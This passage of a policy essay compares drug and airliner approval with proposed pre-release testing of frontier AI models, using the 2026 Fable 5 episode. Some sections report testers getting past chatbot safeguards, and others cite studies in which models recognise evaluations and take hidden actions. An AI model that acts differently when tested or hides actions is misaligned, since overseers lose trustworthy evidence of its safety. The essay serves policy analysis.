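Even an unhurried review misses rare harm. If nobody in a trial of *n* patients suffers a particular injury, the true risk *p* could still be about 3/*n*, because at that risk the chance of seeing no injuries, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is about 5%. A trial of 3,000 patients with no such injuries therefore cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 injuries among a million users. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2017 that 71 of the 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a serious new warning, a safety notice or withdrawal. Companies withdrew only three. Approval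 works as well as it does partly because the FDA keeps collecting reports of harm afterwards.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers also have to prove that their products are safe, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who did this work there, although they were accountable to the FAA for their findings.

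Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could automatically push the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. On one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019, a single faulty sensor triggered the software repeatedly, and the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 House committee report, found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. Boeing made the flight-control software much more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know how much it had changed. A Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 survey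 of employees in that role, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

The FAA did not use its own powers well either. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying anyway while Boeing worked on a fix.

In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA the power to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA may not delegate checks on critical new design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel required by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish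 these employees through their pay.

Delegating checks to a manufacturer's staff works best for familiar parts, where the FAA knows what a good test looks like. It failed on a new feature whose importance only the manufacturer understood. Much of a frontier model is new in this sense, so an AI regulator that relied on developers' staff would face the same problem with much of the model.

### The June 2026 executive order

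President Trump's order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a much weaker check than drug or aircraft approval. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify.

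Under the order, developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help select. The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, although press reports usually describe them as preceding public release. The order states that nothing in its section on this voluntary scheme authorises a mandatory licence. This disclaimer applies only to the scheme, because a later section preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers.

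| | Who sets the standard? | Who runs the tests? | Who must prove the case? | What if no decision comes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 1938 law | Congress and the FDA | The company | The company submits evidence; the FDA must find a reason to refuse | The company may sell the drug |
| Drugs, 1962 law | Congress and the FDA | The company | The company | The drug stays off the market |
| Airliners | The FAA | The manufacturer, whose staff also do many of the FAA's checks | The manufacturer | The aircraft cannot enter service |
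| AI, June 2026 order | The NSA | The government, if the developer agrees | Nobody | The developer may release the model |

Officials finished the details of the scheme in August but kept them secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". In September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Kornbluh still called the scheme secret at the end of November.

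Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them. It is much harder to justify for the threshold, the deadlines and the reasons officials may give for asking a company to wait. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies could come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary steps, which happened within days.

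### How the government took Fable 5 off the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, has much stronger safeguards against helping hackers. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. A person close to the company said in the Miami Herald that officials had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

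On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of the cloud companies that sell access to its models. At least five other companies called officials. On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, and users had lost access by about ten o'clock.

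Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other companies' models could find them without any trick. It argued that no safeguard can stop every such technique, so applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders ask every day. But a source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the report as an isolated finding when it could have fixed the problem or paused access.

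The two sides used different standards. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with what people could already do using other models. Officials worried about the abilities the safeguards were meant to block, because they thought Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model, and a small gap in the safeguards might lead to a larger one. On the evidence made public, Anthropic had the better case about this technique, but it ran the comparison with other models itself.

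### Was access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on two powers over exports. One, from a 2018 law, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets officials tell a company by letter that it needs a licence when its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using the second power against every foreigner.

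A bigger problem is that Fable 5's users never receive the model. They send it questions over the internet and get answers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The government's best reply is that someone who collects enough answers can train a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt ordinary compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can work out much of how such a program was written.

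A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so there was probably little left for a judge to block.

The decision had few internal checks. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said the government had evaluated the risk itself. When asked who did the analysis, he pointed to CAISSI. Yet according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISSI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department restricted a model whose safeguards its own testers considered strong, although they may have formed that opinion after the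 letter went out.

### How the episode ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department's letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), noted that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. The controls on Fable 5 ended on 30 June.

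By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power for government research. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have worried that the government could switch off its best product without notice.

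Other developers also changed how they released models. On 26 June, according to Mayer Brown, another company launched new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, and gave officials the partners' names. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. A person familiar with the matter told Axios the outcome was "a de-facto licensing regime".

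Under a licensing law, a developer would at least know what it had to prove and when it would get an answer. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become quasi-regulators, because they host the models and can report problems. A cloud company that also sells its own AI models has a reason to report a rival's faults more eagerly than its own.

### What government testers examine

CAISSI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House publicly pressed it to join (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). CAISSI tests whether models could help with serious threats such as cyberattacks, and whether users can get around their safeguards. Days after the June order, officials reportedly told CAISSI to stop publishing its results (Center for AI Safety,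 *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*).

Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to block a release either, but developers have given it unusually deep access. Between May and August 2025, according to CyberScoop, it worked with OpenAI on stopping people from using models to make biological and other weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the safeguards removed, and access to its internal monitoring. Testing a model with and without its safeguards shows how hard they are to get past and what the model could do for someone who succeeded.

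The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) stated that its experts had broken the safeguards of every system they tested, though doing so was getting harder. Finding a general way around the safeguards against biological misuse took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

American congressional investigators found it much easier to get past the safeguards on ordinary products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, says its investigators got attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or by suspending an account, but common techniques were enough to get around them. The investigators then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The chatbots had assembled existing information within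 hours, which GAO thought would otherwise take weeks or months.

GAO's tests of the four chatbots show that a safeguard can work as designed against a casual user and still fail against a patient one. A regulator would have to decide which of these users a model's safeguards must stop. The results can't be used to rank the chatbots, because GAO gave them different tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

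The statistics used in drug trials also apply to AI testing. If a model passes 10,000 tests without giving a dangerous answer, its true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that would mean 30,000 dangerous answers daily. This estimate assumes that the test questions resemble real ones and that the model responds the same way to both.

A model might not behave the same way in a test as in real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to judge whether records of AI conversations came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models may well do better.

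Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained a model not to take actions that it hid from its users. The rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and it took more hidden actions when the researchers altered its reasoning to make it less aware of this. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

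Testers can make their tests more realistic, but this can be dangerous. Anthropic cut its internal evaluations off from the live internet, which makes accidents less likely but also makes a test easier for the model to recognise. Testers can also study a model's training data and internal workings, which can reveal problems that don't show in its answers. None of these methods is reliable enough yet for a passed test to prove that a model is safe. A failed test is much better evidence, because it shows that the model can do something dangerous.

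### Danger before anyone can buy the model

Merrell's thalidomide trial harmed people while the FDA was still deciding whether to allow sales. Testing only before public release would miss similar harm from AI, because developers use new models internally for weeks or months first. The hack of Hugging Face involved one of OpenAI's internal research models. In Anthropic's case, the testing itself caused the harm, because Claude's break-ins in April happened during security tests.

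Some lawmakers want earlier checks. Kornbluh describes a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would require government-assigned testers to examine a model before the company releases it or uses it broadly in-house. Senator Mark Kelly proposes grading models by hazard, much as laboratories grade germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to write the standards, which could apply during training, before a model is finished. The FRONTIER Act would also cover internal use, but developers would not need approval before using a model internally.

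On 5 December 2026, the two leading American developers announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected, and both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

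The government had apparently already acted on the warning. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

This is good evidence that voluntary notice can work. But it was an easy case, because the companies depend on the same encryption as everyone else and gained nothing by staying silent. A company that found a fault in a model it was about to sell would have much more to lose by reporting it. The June order would not have guaranteed the warning either, since its 30 days relate to a planned release, and the companies found these weaknesses during internal testing. Because two companies found them independently, a third might find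 them too and tell nobody.

### A state that tests its own model

The NSA has a conflict of interest in deciding whether an AI model is dangerously good at hacking, because it also wants such models for its own use. It protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones, and The Cairo Review cites reports that it has used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems. It might reasonably delay a public release to give defenders time to repair their software, but it might also delay one to keep the advantage for itself.

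If the state built its own models, this conflict would become much worse. The testers and the developers would answer to the same president, as Boeing's checkers and engineers answered to the same company. Congress has since banned interference with those checkers and required an outside body to approve their appointment, and these protections are a starting point. But the FAA, which is independent of Boeing, could also ground the company's aircraft, and a state project might have no outside body with that kind of power.

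An ally could repeat some of the tests. Britain's institute has long experience with American models, and its officials do not owe their jobs to an American president. They could not stop an American project, but Congress would learn something if the two governments' testers disagreed. A second opinion would be most useful on a secret military model, but a president could refuse the British testers access to it.

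### An agency, a court or an evaluator?

When few models are dangerous, whoever refuses to release every model that a test flags may mostly refuse safe ones. Suppose 2 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. For every 100 models, it will flag an average of 1.6 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones, so only about 14% of flagged models are dangerous.

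Holding flagged models for a short time can still be worthwhile. If a dangerous model would do $20 billion of damage, releasing a flagged model carries an expected loss of $2.8 billion. A ten-day hold that costs the developer and its customers $100 million is worth it if the extra days allow a better test. A hold that lasts a year because nobody runs the second test could cost more than it saves. The power to stop a release quickly and the power to keep it stopped therefore need different safeguards, and the two powers might belong to different people.

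| | Agency | Court | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge | Good, if Congress pays for experts | Depends on the two sides' witnesses | Usually the best |
| Speed | Hours, as with Fable 5 | 17 days for Anthropic's first order in California; 200 days for the ruling in Washington | Immediate, if it is already inside the company |
| Who can put pressure on it? | The president and the industry | Very few people | The developer that pays it or lets it in |
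| Who can correct its mistakes? | A court | A higher court | An agency or a court, if the law provides for it |

An evaluator inside the company is the most likely to notice a danger early. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, the evaluator can only report an imminent danger, and the model can stay in use until an official or a judge acts. Congress could instead let the evaluator's report pause the model for a few days. A brief pause is easier to defend than a permanent veto, which would be risky to give to a private body because nobody elected it and a rival developer might influence it.

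The agency would then have to decide whether to extend the pause, because it can order more tests and see classified evidence that the evaluator cannot. It should have to publish its reasons, except for details that would help an attacker. A judge who had to review the decision within days could stop officials from using it to punish a company, which the California court found they had done to Anthropic earlier in 2026. Judges are much better at recognising a bad motive or a missing explanation than at deciding whether a model is safe.

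Congress would still have to choose what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Drug law offers a compromise: if the regulator doesn't respond, a small trial can go ahead but general sale cannot. An AI law could similarly let a developer supply a model to a few hundred organisations that had agreed to monitoring, while public release waited for an explicit decision. Anthropic already releases Mythos 5 in roughly this way. Hospitals and power companies would have time to repair their software before the public release, and the developer would earn some income while it waited. Early access would be valuable, so the law would need published criteria for selecting the organisations.
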